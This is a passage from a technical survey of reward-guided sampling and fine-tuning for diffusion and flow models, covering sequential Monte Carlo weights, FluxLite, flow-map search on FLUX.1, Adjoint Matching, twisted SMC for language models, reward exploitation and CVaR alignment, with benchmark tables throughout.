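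The two nested versions are indistinguishable at this sample size. All the particle methods use the same number of diffusion-model evaluations, but the nested ones score eight times as many candidates with the reward model. More particles helped more than nesting did. With eight particles, base proposals reached 57% and nested proposals about 70%. Ou and colleagues' sampler with base proposals reached only 27% with eight particles, but their set-up was different, so the figures can't be compared directly.

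When the reward model takes a lot of compute, the sampler can also use it less often. *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses which steps to guide and resample. It estimates the average of exp(value) at each step from a few fully guided runs, then uses dynamic programming to select the steps that minimise a bound on the distance from the fully guided path. In a toxic-text test, guiding 15 steps cut the time per generation from 204 to 38 seconds, while the share of texts that were both toxic and unique fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. The initial runs take extra time, but their outputs are usable samples.

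### FluxLite: changing rates and weights together

The log-weight can also be written for arbitrary rates Q′. Let ρ̂_t be the intermediate tilted distribution. Then

dA_t/dt = ∂_t log ρ̂_t(x) + Σ_y [Q′_t(x→y) − Q′_t(y→x) ρ̂_t(y)/ρ̂_t(x)]

This is the rate at which the probability of x should grow, minus the growth the jumps already provide. In *LEAPS*, Holderrieth, Albergo and Jaakkola (2025) use the formula to sample from distributions known up to a constant. They prove that the weights are equal exactly when the unweighted particles already follow the intended path.

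In *FluxLite*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose Q′ so that the weights grow as evenly as possible. FluxLite is the discrete version of DriftLite, which adds a drift and corrects for it in the weight. Adding jumps from x to y raises the log-weight's growth rate at x and lowers it at y, without changing the target.

If jumps between all pairs of sequences were allowed, there would be an explicit solution with equal weights. With D possible sequences, probability should flow from x to y at the rate

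max(0, ∂_t ρ̂_t(y) − ∂_t ρ̂_t(x)) / D

so that it moves from sequences that should grow less to those that should grow more. For text, D is astronomically large and the base model changes only one position per jump. FluxLite therefore keeps the base model's jumps and mixes two sets of rates:

Q′ = θ₁ Q_t(x→y) + θ₂ Q_t(x→y) exp(r_t(y) − r_t(x))

Both coefficients must be non-negative, because a jump rate can't be negative. As in DriftLite, solving a small least-squares problem gives the values that minimise the variance of dA_t/dt.

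In the tea and coffee example, setting θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1/(1 + t/2) makes the mixture exact, so all weights stay equal. These values gradually slow the tripled-coffee sampler until its rates match the even split in the last row of the table.

The first experiment used sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of five, so that the exact answer was computable. Ren and colleagues tested four settings, either tilting by a reward or sharpening the distribution, with either masked or random-token noise. Each run used 4,000 particles and 80 steps, and they repeated it with ten random seeds. In the best setting, the KL divergence from the target to the samples was 115 times smaller than with discrete Feynman–Kac correctors. In one of the four settings, the correctors occasionally failed badly on a single seed. There are only 125 possible finished sequences, so 4,000 particles can cover them all,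 which is impossible for text.

Gains were smaller in a test with a trained model on a 16 × 16 grid of magnetic spins. The error in spin correlations was typically 5 to 7 times lower than with the correctors, and the advantage persisted from 100 to 5,000 particles.

FluxLite's weights contain the ratio ρ̂_t(y)/ρ̂_t(x), which a trained model only approximates. Ren and colleagues bound the resulting error by a multiple of the square root of the training loss. The multiple grows when the tilt favours sequences that the base model rarely visits. The correctors' weights for reward tilting don't need this ratio.

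### Back to a continuous space

*Categorical Flow Maps* uses continuous motion instead of jumps. It represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and moves Gaussian noise towards these vectors along straight lines. The sequence now has a velocity, a score and a flow map, so the continuous sampler with look-ahead guidance applies again. The network predicts the end of a trajectory as probabilities over tokens at each position, so it is trained with a cross-entropy loss.

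The difficulty, as mentioned earlier, is that the reward model was trained on definite tokens, but a learned flow map may predict a mixture, such as 60% tea and 40% coffee. One option is to give the reward model this soft prediction anyway. Another is to train a reward model on soft inputs. A third is *straight-through* rounding, in which the reward model scores the most likely token but the gradient passes back as if no rounding had happened. This consistently gave stronger guidance in the paper's experiments.

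Rounding complicates the weights, however. The rounded reward is constant except where the most likely token changes, so its true gradient is almost always zero. The straight-through gradient is therefore not the gradient of the reward that the sampler evaluates. The integral formula for the log-weight assumes guidance by the true gradient and an exact flow map, but neither condition holds. The path-probability ratio would still be valid.

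The steering test used black-and-white MNIST digits, treated each pixel as a token with two possible values, and rewarded zeros. A classifier recognised 84.7% of the images as zeros with flow-map look-ahead, 82.5% with the denoiser's prediction and 83.1% when the reward model scored the noisy image directly. The flow map also gave the best image quality, but the differences are small, and a vocabulary of two is much easier to handle than the tens of thousands of tokens in a text model.

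## What tilting and search achieve in practice

Most published image experiments measure reward scores, and few check whether the samples follow the tilted distribution. The methods with the highest scores usually search for high-reward samples instead of sampling from that distribution.

### Sampling and search

The simplest search is *best-of-N*, which draws N finished samples from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose a sample has a higher reward than a fraction u of the base model's samples. If there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies its probability by

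N u^(N−1)

whereas the tilt multiplies it by exp(r)/Z. Only the ranking matters to best-of-N. If every reward doubles, the tilted distribution becomes sharper, but best-of-N returns the same images as before.

The KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution to the base model is log N − (N−1)/N, whatever the reward. For N = 256 this is about 4.5. In the earlier example of an image with 100 independent details, the tilted distribution had a divergence of 36.8, so best-of-256 can't come close to it.

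A sampler can also search during the run. The algorithm of Sabour and colleagues has a sampling mode, which computes log-weights and resamples with them, and a search mode, which doesn't compute them. In search mode, it makes several copies of each particle, lets the noise separate them, and at regular intervals keeps the copies with the highest intermediate reward. The reward's gradient still guides the particles, and the guidance can be stronger because no weight has to correct for it.

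The output of this search has no explicit formula and depends on the variant. The best settings for search also differ from those for sampling. On MNIST, only half-strength guidance matched the tilted distribution in sampling, but a stronger setting, with an extra drift of roughly (1−t)/t times the gradient, produced the most zeros in search. Sabour and colleagues used a scaled-down version of that drift in their text-to-image experiments, all of which ran in search mode.

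### Flow-map search on FLUX.1 [dev]

Their larger benchmark, UniGenBench++, has 600 prompts with four images each. A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model checks each image against criteria such as the right layout or correctly written text, and the score is the percentage of criteria met. The reward for steering came from a different vision-language model and measured how strongly it favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether the prompt was a correct caption for the image. Using separate models for steering and scoring makes the result more credible, although two models of the same type may share some errors.

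| Method | Trajectories per prompt | Network evaluations per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] alone | 4 | 180 | 61.8 |
| Best-of-N | 256 | 11,520 | 73.8 |
| Guided search, denoiser | 256 | 11,520 | 72.9 |
| Guided search, one-step flow map | 256 | 3,840 | 74.9 |
| Guided search, two-step flow map | 256 | 6,720 | 75.6 |

Guided search scored slightly higher than best-of-N and used a third as many evaluations when a one-step flow map predicted the finished image. When the denoiser made the prediction instead, the gradient barely improved the score. At 2,880 evaluations, for example, guided search with the denoiser and best-of-N both scored 70.9.

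The flow map's advantage grows with the budget. Guided search scored 67.6 with 480 evaluations, and best-of-N needed 720 to match it. With 1,920 evaluations, guided search scored 73.3, and best-of-N needed between 5,760 and 11,520 to do as well. Guided search with a four-step prediction used 12,480 evaluations and scored 75.1, no better than with a two-step prediction.

The flow map can be a useful predictor even if its own images are poor. Its four-step samples scored 58.2 and met the text-writing criterion only 3.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% for FLUX.1 [dev]. Guided search with a one-step flow map still reached 46.6% on that criterion, because the full many-step process produces the final image.

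These evaluation counts leave out backward passes. The denoiser version needs a backward pass at each step, yet its count is the same as best-of-N's. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be slower than gradient-free ones at the same settings, so the saving in time is probably less than threefold.

Plain best-of-N on FLUX.1 [schnell], a distilled model that generates an image in four steps, achieved the highest score in the comparison, 77.4, with 256 samples and 1,024 evaluations. Keeping the best four of eight schnell images scored 71.3 with 32 evaluations, slightly above best-of-N on FLUX.1 [dev] with 2,880 evaluations. Guided search on FLUX.1 [dev] scored 77.0 when schnell supplied the predictions, but it used almost four times as much compute as best-of-N on schnell.

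On this benchmark, the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of search method. Sabour and colleagues suggest that schnell's adversarial distillation improves quality but reduces diversity by concentrating samples on the most probable modes. They argue that selection alone would fail when images from those modes rarely satisfy the reward, as with a reward for a clock showing exactly 4:45 or for a scene that must fit inside a keyhole on a black background. They support this with example images rather than a measured success rate.

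The same benchmark includes two samplers designed to sample from the tilted distribution, each with 64 particles. Using the denoiser's predictions and 2,880 evaluations, Feynman–Kac steering scored 66.1 and DAS, which also uses the reward's gradient, scored 66.4. Best-of-N scored 70.9 with the same number of evaluations. Flow-map predictions raised the two samplers' scores to 68.8 and 68.1. Exact samples from a mild tilt would also score below the best few of 64, so the lower scores don't show that the two methods sampled badly.

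The other benchmark was GenEval, with a combination of four learned scores for human preference and prompt match as the reward:

| Method | Network evaluations | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] alone | 180 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], best-of-N | 1,440 | 0.75 |
| Flow map, best-of-N | 128 | 0.73 |
| Flow map, repeated best-of-N | 1,280 | 0.76 |
| Flow map, gradient ascent on the starting noise | 1,280 | 0.71 |
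| Guided search, denoiser | 350 | 0.75 |
| Guided search, flow map | 1,400 | 0.79 |

At roughly equal budgets, guided search beat the best selection method by 0.03. This is weak evidence that guided search is better, because the table has no error bars and Huang and colleagues measured only 0.77 for the same search in their own comparison. Most of the gain took little compute, since best-of-N on the flow map reached 0.73 with fewer evaluations than four ordinary FLUX images need. Optimizing the starting noise by gradient ascent on the reward did worse than selection. Sabour and colleagues think the gains were small because FLUX.1 [dev] had already been trained on human preferences.

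Neither benchmark measures how much the images for a prompt differ from one another, so the cost in diversity is unknown.

### Feynman–Kac steering on images and text

The experiments on Feynman–Kac steering are an earlier point of reference, and they do include diversity. In the main image tests, Singhal and colleagues steered several versions of Stable Diffusion with ImageReward and a strong tilt of λ = 10. They ran four particles and reported the one with the highest reward, so the last stage was again a search. The fine-tuned models in the table learned from pairs of preferred and rejected images:

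| Model | One sample | Fine-tuned, one sample | Best of four | Steered, four particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | – | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The numbers are GenEval scores, which are independent of the steering reward. Most of the improvement comes from having four images to choose from, and resampling during the run adds 0.01 to 0.02 on the two larger models. Steering takes about as long as drawing four independent samples (43.5 versus 42.3 seconds on Stable Diffusion XL), so the comparison with best-of-four is fair in computing time. The comparison with fine-tuning is less even, because it sets the best of four steered particles against a single sample from the fine-tuned model.

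Singhal and colleagues also report that the steered Stable Diffusion 2.1 beats the unsteered XL model, which has three times as many parameters. The steered model is faster than XL when its particles run on two GPUs (9.1 seconds against 11.5), but slower on one GPU (17.4 seconds).

One of their experiments compares gradients with selection directly, on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Sampler | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds |
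|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.19 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| One sample, gradient guidance | 0.67 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Best of four | 0.74 | 0.52 | 7.3 |
| Steered, four particles | 0.90 | 0.55 | 8.1 |
| Steered with gradient guidance, four particles | 1.29 | 0.56 | 55 |

Gradient guidance on its own more than tripled ImageReward, the reward it was following, but left GenEval unchanged. Picking the best of four ordinary images did better on both measures in about a third of the time. Adding gradients to the steered sampler also improved ImageReward much more than GenEval. Reporting only the steering reward would have greatly overstated how much the gradients helped images match their prompts.

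The researchers measured diversity as the average squared distance between image embeddings within a batch from Stable Diffusion XL. Independent samples scored 0.29. Steering at λ = 10 reduced this to 0.11 and raised the average GenEval score of all the particles from 0.56 to 0.60. At λ = 2, diversity was 0.21 and the GenEval score was 0.59, so the weaker tilt kept most of the gain and lost much less diversity.

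Resampling during the run matters more when the desired property is rare. With the discrete text model MDLM, whose samples are toxic 0.3% of the time, the best of eight independent samples was toxic in 3.7% of cases. Steering eight particles raised this to 53%. A second classifier, not used for steering, gave rates of 11% and 48%, so the effect doesn't depend on quirks of the first classifier.

For common properties, taking the best of a few more independent samples works just as well as steering. SSD-LM, a text diffusion model with continuous states, wrote grammatically acceptable text 68% of the time. Steering with four particles raised this to 96%, while taking the best of four independent samples gave 94% and the best of eight gave 97%.

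SSD-LM's continuous states also allow gradient guidance towards toxic text. Guidance on a single trajectory made 22% of the samples toxic, but the text became much less natural, with perplexity rising from 23 to 40. Eight particles without gradients reached 25% at a perplexity of 24. Combining four particles with gradients from a classifier trained on noisy text gave the highest rate, 56%, at a perplexity of 36. The two approaches complement each other here because gradients can lead to samples that the base model rarely produces, and selection discards some of the trajectories that guidance has spoiled.

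### Guidance without weights in late 2026

More recent methods try to get the benefit of guidance without the cost of a full gradient. In Steepest Guidance, from September 2026, Takakura and colleagues follow the gradient of the plain expected reward. At each step they draw four or eight approximate completions of the noisy image and compute

2ε_t λ · (average of r(x₁) ∇ log p(x₁ | x_t) over the completions)

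where p(x₁ | x_t) is the probability density of a completion x₁. This needs the reward's values but not its gradient, so it also works for rewards such as the size of the compressed image file.

Their main image table covers one prompt, for a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, with 32 images per entry. The baselines are an estimate of Doob's h-transform from completions and SVDD, a selection method that tries several next positions at each step and keeps one with a high predicted reward:

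| Model and reward | Unguided | Doob estimate | SVDD | Steepest Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | −0.39 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 20.97 | 21.38 | 21.84 | 21.90 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], ImageReward | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.66 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], PickScore | 21.45 | 22.10 | 22.42 | 22.62 |

On Stable Diffusion, the leads over SVDD are within the sampling error for 32 images, but the ImageReward lead on FLUX is far larger than that error. In every row, samples are scored with the same reward that was used to steer them, and the table doesn't include run times or a measure of diversity. Given the gradient-guidance result on Stable Diffusion 1.5, we can't assume that these gains carry over to an independent score.

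Takakura and colleagues checked the output distribution on a one-dimensional example with modes at −3 and 3 and a reward of 10 for positive values. The Doob estimate sometimes put samples in the wrong mode. Steepest Guidance found the right mode but gave the samples the wrong distribution within it. A regularised version, which adds a multiple of the base score and extra noise, came close to the exact distribution. On images, this version reached a given level of blueness with a smaller drop in ImageReward, which they used as a rough measure of how far the images had moved from the base model.

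Best-of-N Guidance, from October 2026, uses selection to decide where to push. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, run N particles together and at several intermediate steps score the denoiser's prediction for each one. The particle with the best prediction continues unguided. The score of every other particle i gains a term that, on the straight-line path, is

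t/(1−t)² · (D_best − D_i)

where D_i is that particle's own prediction and D_best is the winner's. This has the same form as the identity for the ideal push ∇V_t, with the winner's prediction in place of the average high-reward completion. The paper proves that one gets this term from a weighted average of the predictions by letting λ go to infinity. In that limit, the weighted average is simply the winner. The method therefore doesn't aim at the tilted distribution for any particular λ, although the paper also describes a softer version with finite λ.

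The predictions require no extra evaluations of the diffusion model and no gradients, so the main added computation is scoring them. Best-of-N Guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with plain best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo, though this count doesn't measure the size of the gains. Kim and colleagues also report that it ran 1.6 times as fast as LiDAR, an earlier guidance method that first generates a set of finished images and uses them to steer sampling, and that its ImageReward score was 1.3 times as high. The ratio of scores is hard to interpret because ImageReward can be negative and its zero point is arbitrary.

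In the paper's examples, the images in a batch have different layouts even when the whole batch is pulled towards one prediction, whereas resampling produces near-copies.

RadAG, from November 2026, keeps the reward's gradient but makes it cheaper to compute. The usual gradient passes back through the reward model, the image decoder and every layer of the generator. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, stop at one block of the network and use the gradient there to change its attention, which controls how strongly each part of the image draws on the others. Each step works as follows:

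1. Run the network to get the velocity v, predict the finished image from it, and compute the reward.
2. Find how the reward depends on the attention scores in the chosen block.
3. Shift those scores in the direction that lowers the reward, and rerun the network from that block to get a worse velocity v_adv.
4. Move the sample with v + w(v − v_adv), where w > 0 sets the strength.

The last step has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but uses a deliberately low-reward velocity, v_adv, in place of the velocity computed without the prompt. Jeon and Kim prove that, for small shifts, this step raises the reward of the predicted image by w times the amount that v_adv lowers it. The backward pass through the generator is more than six times faster than in diffusion posterior sampling.

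The RadAG experiments used two sizes of the image model FLUX.2-klein, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and took PickScore and an aesthetic score as rewards. RadAG achieved the highest target reward in every setting and took 30% to 65% less time than methods that use full gradients or select among candidates. Time on the same GPU is a better measure of compute here than the number of network evaluations, because it includes the backward passes and the reward model. The reward used for evaluation is again the one that steered sampling, so the results show that RadAG increases a given reward efficiently, but not that people would prefer its images.

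### Where exact weights met a test

None of the large image comparisons shows whether a sampler reached the tilted distribution. Sabour and colleagues tested their weights only on the two-dimensional ring and on MNIST digits. Most other tests against a trusted reference use small molecules, where conventional simulations supply the correct answer, or synthetic problems with known solutions.

The newer guidance methods could in principle have weights too. Each adds a vector that is fixed before the step's noise is drawn, which is all the path-probability ratio requires. RadAG would have to run with noise instead of as an ODE, and the regularised version of Steepest Guidance would have to keep the base model's noise level. But at the guidance strengths that give the best benchmark results, the weights would probably collapse.

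Testing a sampler on a large image model is feasible when the reward is mild. Sabour and colleagues reweighted 51,200 samples for their MNIST reference. Generating that many unguided FLUX.1 [dev] images for one prompt would take 2.3 million evaluations, at 45 per image. Their best-of-256 run on UniGenBench++ used three times as many evaluations.

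## Tilting compared with fine-tuning as a way to align a model

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty and tilting at sampling time both aim at the tilted distribution, but they do the extra computation at different times. A tilting sampler estimates the push towards high reward again for every image. Fine-tuning learns this push once, during training, and stores it in the parameters, so generating an image takes no more computation than it did with the original model.

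### Adjoint Matching

The closest fine-tuning counterpart to exact tilting is Adjoint Matching, the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. It trains a copy of the base network, whose velocity is written b^θ_t here. The goal is b^θ_t = b_t + ε_t∇V_t at the memoryless noise level ε_t = (1−t)/t. At that noise level the base drift b_t + ε_t s_t simplifies to 2b_t(x) − x/t, and each round of training works as follows:

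1. Generate a batch of trajectories with the copy, using the drift 2b^θ_t(x) − x/t and noise level ε_t.
2. Compute the reward's gradient at each finished sample, g₁ = ∇r(x₁).
3. Carry this vector back along the trajectory with g_{t−h} = g_t + h Jᵀg_t, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the *base* drift at x_t.
4. Train the copy by least squares to output b_t(x_t) + ε_t g_t at the points the trajectories visited, treating those points and the vectors g_t as fixed.

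The quantity g_t measures how much r(x₁) would change if x_t shifted slightly and the base drift carried the shift forward with the same later noise. Differentiating V_t = log E[exp(r(x₁)) | x_t] therefore gives an average of g_t over base trajectories, each weighted by exp(r(x₁)). An ideally steered sampler produces trajectories in these proportions without weights. Once the copy matches this sampler, the unweighted average of g_t at each point is ∇V_t, so the regression leaves the copy unchanged. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the regression leaves no other velocity unchanged.

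At sampling time, the estimate takes the logarithm of an average over a finite number of completions, which biases it. Training avoids this bias because its regression needs only plain averages, which it can spread over many rounds. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches the solution.

For one-dimensional standard Gaussian data and the reward r(x) = x, the vector g_t is t/((1−t)² + t²) on every trajectory. At t = ½, the base velocity is zero and both g_t and ε_t are 1, so the copy learns a velocity of 1 at every x. This is the correct velocity for the tilted distribution, a Gaussian with mean 1. After training, one can sample with the ODE, without noise.

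Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model with λ times ImageReward as the reward. They compared it with DRaFT-1, which maximises the reward by differentiating through the last sampling step and has no KL penalty. HPSv2 is a learned preference score that they did not train on, and diversity is the average distance between image features for the same prompt:

| Model | HPSv2 | Diversity |
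|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching kept clearly more diversity. But these models are very unlikely to be sampling from the tilted distribution. At λ = 12,500, an ImageReward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an image's odds by e^125, so nearly all exact samples for a prompt would come from the top of the reward's range. The trained model still has two-thirds of the base model's diversity, which suggests that training stopped well before the model reached that distribution.

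Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward, whereas policy-gradient methods need only reward values. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate several images per prompt and make the steps that led to above-average images more probable. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes them as bringing group-wise policy optimisation to flow models. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* adds a KL penalty and an estimate of each step's value to counter high-reward but unnatural samples.

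### Penalising early changes more than late ones

Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, question whether the tilted distribution is the right target, because tilting moves probability between modes even when the user only wants to change something within each mode. In their example, two equally likely clouds of points, with variances 0.25 and 0.5, are centred on a horizontal axis, and the reward −y²/2 favours points near the axis. The tighter cloud has a higher average reward, so at λ = 10 tilting gives it 57% of the samples, however far apart the clouds are.

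Their remedy is to multiply the penalty on the added drift by a weight w(t) that is large early in the run. Since these models generate an image's coarse features first and its details later, the copy stays close to the base model while the coarse features form and can adjust the details afterward. In the algorithm, only the regression target changes, to b_t + ε_t g_t/w(t).

On MNIST digits with brightness as the reward, ordinary Adjoint Matching reached an average brightness of 0.176 by producing 18.0% zeros and only 3.4% ones. The weighted version reached 0.180 with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. In the two-cloud example, switching to the low penalty at t = 0.25 helped little, because the clouds had not yet separated. Switching at t = 0.5 or later kept the clouds' shares the same as in the base model. Beyler and Bach have not yet tested the method on large image models.

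A sampler can aim at the same modified target without training. When the early penalty is very large, the fine-tuned model follows the base model up to the switching time and tilts only what comes after. A sampler can imitate this by running a single base trajectory to the switching time, splitting it into N copies, and resampling only among copies of the same parent. Resampling then can't move probability between coarse features that the parent has already fixed.

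### How fine-tuning loses modes

In practice, a fine-tuned model can lose modes that the tilted distribution contains. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence that fine-tuning minimises, from the network's distribution to the tilted one. In the earlier two-mode example, the tilted distribution gives the rare mode 17% of the probability. A network that drops this mode and reproduces the common one perfectly has a divergence of only log(1/0.83) ≈ 0.19 from the target. This kind of fine-tuning also learns only from the network's own samples, so once the network stops producing the rare mode, the training data contains no examples of it.

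The optimum still contains both modes, so the mode loss comes from training rather than from the target. Experiments by Kim and colleagues on Gaussian mixtures support this. Fine-tuned networks missed modes even when they had the exact gradient of the target's log-density built in. A network with the same built-in gradient found all the modes when it was trained from scratch with the same objective. Starting from the pretrained model seems to have been part of the problem.

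Tilting's main error comes instead from using a finite set of particles. They can also miss a mode, but adding particles reduces this error. A fine-tuned model has no such adjustment at sampling time unless one adds weights, which the path-probability ratio makes possible. To compute them, one runs the fine-tuned model at the memoryless noise level and treats g = 2(b^θ_t − b_t), twice the difference between the two drifts, as guidance of the base model. If fine-tuning succeeded perfectly, every trajectory has the same weight, Z. Otherwise the weights correct the samples towards the tilted distribution, and their spread shows how much correction the samples need. Computing the weights takes an extra evaluation of the base network at each step. Weighting can't restore a mode that the fine-tuned model never generates, and at λ = 12,500 the weights would certainly collapse.

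### When fine-tuning pays for itself

If fine-tuning takes C units of compute and each tilted image takes c more units than an image from a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning uses less compute in total after C/c images. The settings of Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of C/c. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 epochs with an effective batch size of 256. If each epoch processes one batch, training generates 51,200 images. Their tilting sampler, DAS, normally used 16 particles per prompt and returned one image.

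Both procedures need gradients, and a trajectory with backward passes takes perhaps three times the computation of a plain one. Training then takes as much computation as 153,600 plain trajectories. A tilted image takes as much as 48, compared with 1 for an image from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore takes less computation in total once more than 153,600/47, or about 3,300, images are generated. With 4 particles, this threshold rises to about 14,000. These figures depend on the assumed computation for gradients and ignore the reward model's computation, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

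A popular image service would pass the break-even point within minutes, while a researcher who needs 100 images for each of 20 rewards would never reach it. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* points out that fine-tuning has to start again for every new model, reward and version. Finding the right λ also takes several fine-tuning runs, and trying five values moves the break-even point for 16 particles to about 16,000 images. A tilting sampler needs tuning too, but each trial takes only a few images. It can also change the balance between two rewards without training, as Kim and colleagues did with an aesthetic score and a measure of prompt match.

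Several methods split the computation between training and sampling. *DeRaDiff* fine-tunes a model once, then approximates the effect of other penalty strengths during sampling. For finished samples, if the fine-tuned model's density is ρ₁ exp(λr)/Z, its ratio to the base density ρ₁ is proportional to exp(λr). Raising that ratio to the power λ′/λ gives the tilt for strength λ′, up to a constant factor.

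*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses the same kind of ratio to transfer a reward from a smaller model to a larger one. It steers the larger model by comparing the smaller model before and after fine-tuning. For an ideally fine-tuned model at the memoryless noise level, the difference between the two scores at time t is exactly ∇V_t, the gradient of the value function, which is hard to estimate from completions. A larger model with a different distribution has a different value function, so the transferred gradient is approximate.

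*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses search at sampling time to collect varied, high-reward samples, then trains the model on them, and repeats the two stages. The method doesn't need a differentiable reward and also works for discrete diffusion.

### The same value function in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards the same kind of tilted distribution. A language model writes one token at a time, so its half-finished samples are partial texts, which the base model could complete in different ways. With the value function V defined as before, the ideal sampler is again Doob's h-transform, which multiplies the base probability of each next token by exp(V after the token − V before it). Every text begins from the same prompt, so there is no starting noise to tilt. According to Domingo-Enrich and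 colleagues, this is why a plain KL penalty works for language models but leaves a bias in most diffusion models.

In 2024, Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and colleagues applied *twisted sequential Monte Carlo* to language models. They trained a network ψ, the twist function, to approximate exp(V) for partial texts. The sampler writes several texts in parallel, and each new token multiplies a text's weight by

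ψ(after)/ψ(before) · p(token)/q(token)

where p is the base model's probability and q the proposal's. This is the path-probability weight with log ψ as the intermediate reward. The last step uses the true reward, so an inaccurate ψ makes the weights less even without changing the target.

The same work used sequential Monte Carlo to bound log Z from above and below. Such bounds can also help test how close a fine-tuned model is to the tilted distribution. With λ absorbed into the reward, the model's average reward minus its KL divergence from the base model equals log Z minus its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. The divergence from the base model is hard to compute for most diffusion models, which is one reason image papers report reward scores instead.

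### When the reward is wrong

Rewards are usually learned approximations of what people want, and they have flaws. An exact sampler reproduces those flaws faithfully. Suppose one image in a million from the base model has an artefact that the reward model overrates by Δ, and all other images score the same. The artefact's share after tilting depends on λΔ:

| λΔ | Share of images with the artefact |
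|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 77% |

The KL penalty keeps artefacts rare only while λΔ is well below log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. Above that value, the correct tilted distribution consists mostly of artefacts, so a sampler that matches it more accurately produces worse output.

Search has no λ to set this limit. Best-of-N still limits the artefact by accident, since the best of 256 images contains it only 0.03% of the time. Search with gradients can move samples to outputs the base model almost never produces, so the artefact's rarity gives little protection.

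Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their search can exploit loopholes in a vision-language model's judgement, and found that the yes/no question must be detailed enough to rule these out. Their question for UniGenBench++ therefore also told the model to answer no if the image was blurry or pixelated. Such additions close only the loopholes that are already known. In their test with a scene inside a keyhole, search with the denoiser's prediction raised the reward by darkening the surroundings, but often failed to move the whole scene into the keyhole.

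*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) traces part of the problem to samplers working on pixels or latent variables, which have so many dimensions that a method can satisfy a reward with noise that has no visible meaning. The paper instead optimises the embedding of the empty prompt that classifier-free guidance uses.

Kim and colleagues designed DAS specifically to raise a reward without exploiting it. The sampler uses the denoiser's prediction, full guidance and path-probability weights. It also *tempers* the reward by phasing it in gradually. At step k of 100, the intermediate reward is the predicted reward times

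min(1, 1.008^k − 1)

which is 0.49 halfway through and reaches 1 after about 90 steps. This plays the same role as the factor t in the earlier formulas. Without tempering, even 32 particles gave images with high aesthetic scores but low ImageReward scores. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles scored well on both.

The researchers steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an aesthetic score or PickScore and evaluated the images with other preference scores. Fine-tuned models mostly had high target rewards but low diversity and weak results on the other scores. One fine-tuning method, AlignProp, eventually produced unrecognisable images, even with a KL penalty, so the comparison used checkpoints from before that point. Guidance without weights preserved diversity but barely raised the target reward. DAS did well on the target reward, diversity and the other preference scores.

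Their clearest numerical comparison limits each method to 1,024 queries of the true aesthetic score. From the answers, each method learns a substitute reward. SEIKO then fine-tunes the model on the substitute, and DAS tilts towards it:

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (SEIKO) | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| Tilting (DAS) | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

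The two methods reached similar aesthetic scores, but the fine-tuned images did far worse on ImageReward, which neither method optimised.

This is good evidence that DAS exploits rewards less than the fine-tuning methods of 2023 and 2024, although the comparison doesn't include Adjoint Matching. It is weaker evidence that the tilted distribution itself protects against exploitation. The main experiments used λ = 100 for the aesthetic score and λ = 10,000 for PickScore. At λ = 100, an aesthetic score 0.1 higher multiplies an image's odds by 22,000, and 16 particles can't get close to such a target. Part of the protection therefore probably comes from the small number of particles, just as some of Adjoint Matching's diversity probably comes from limited training. The effect of tempering fits this explanation, because tempering changes the path but not the final target. However, when Kim and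 colleagues raised the number of particles to 128 with PickScore as the reward, an independent preference score kept rising too.

### Protecting against the worst samples

A high average reward can hide a few very bad samples. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, replace the average with *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst samples. The cost c(x) is the negative of the reward. For the worst fifth,

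CVaR = min over η of { η + 5 E[max(0, c(x) − η)] }

and the best η is the cost that a fifth of the samples exceed. Now minimise CVaR plus α times the KL divergence from the base model. For a fixed η, the solution is an ordinary tilted distribution with the reward

−(5/α) max(0, c(x) − η)

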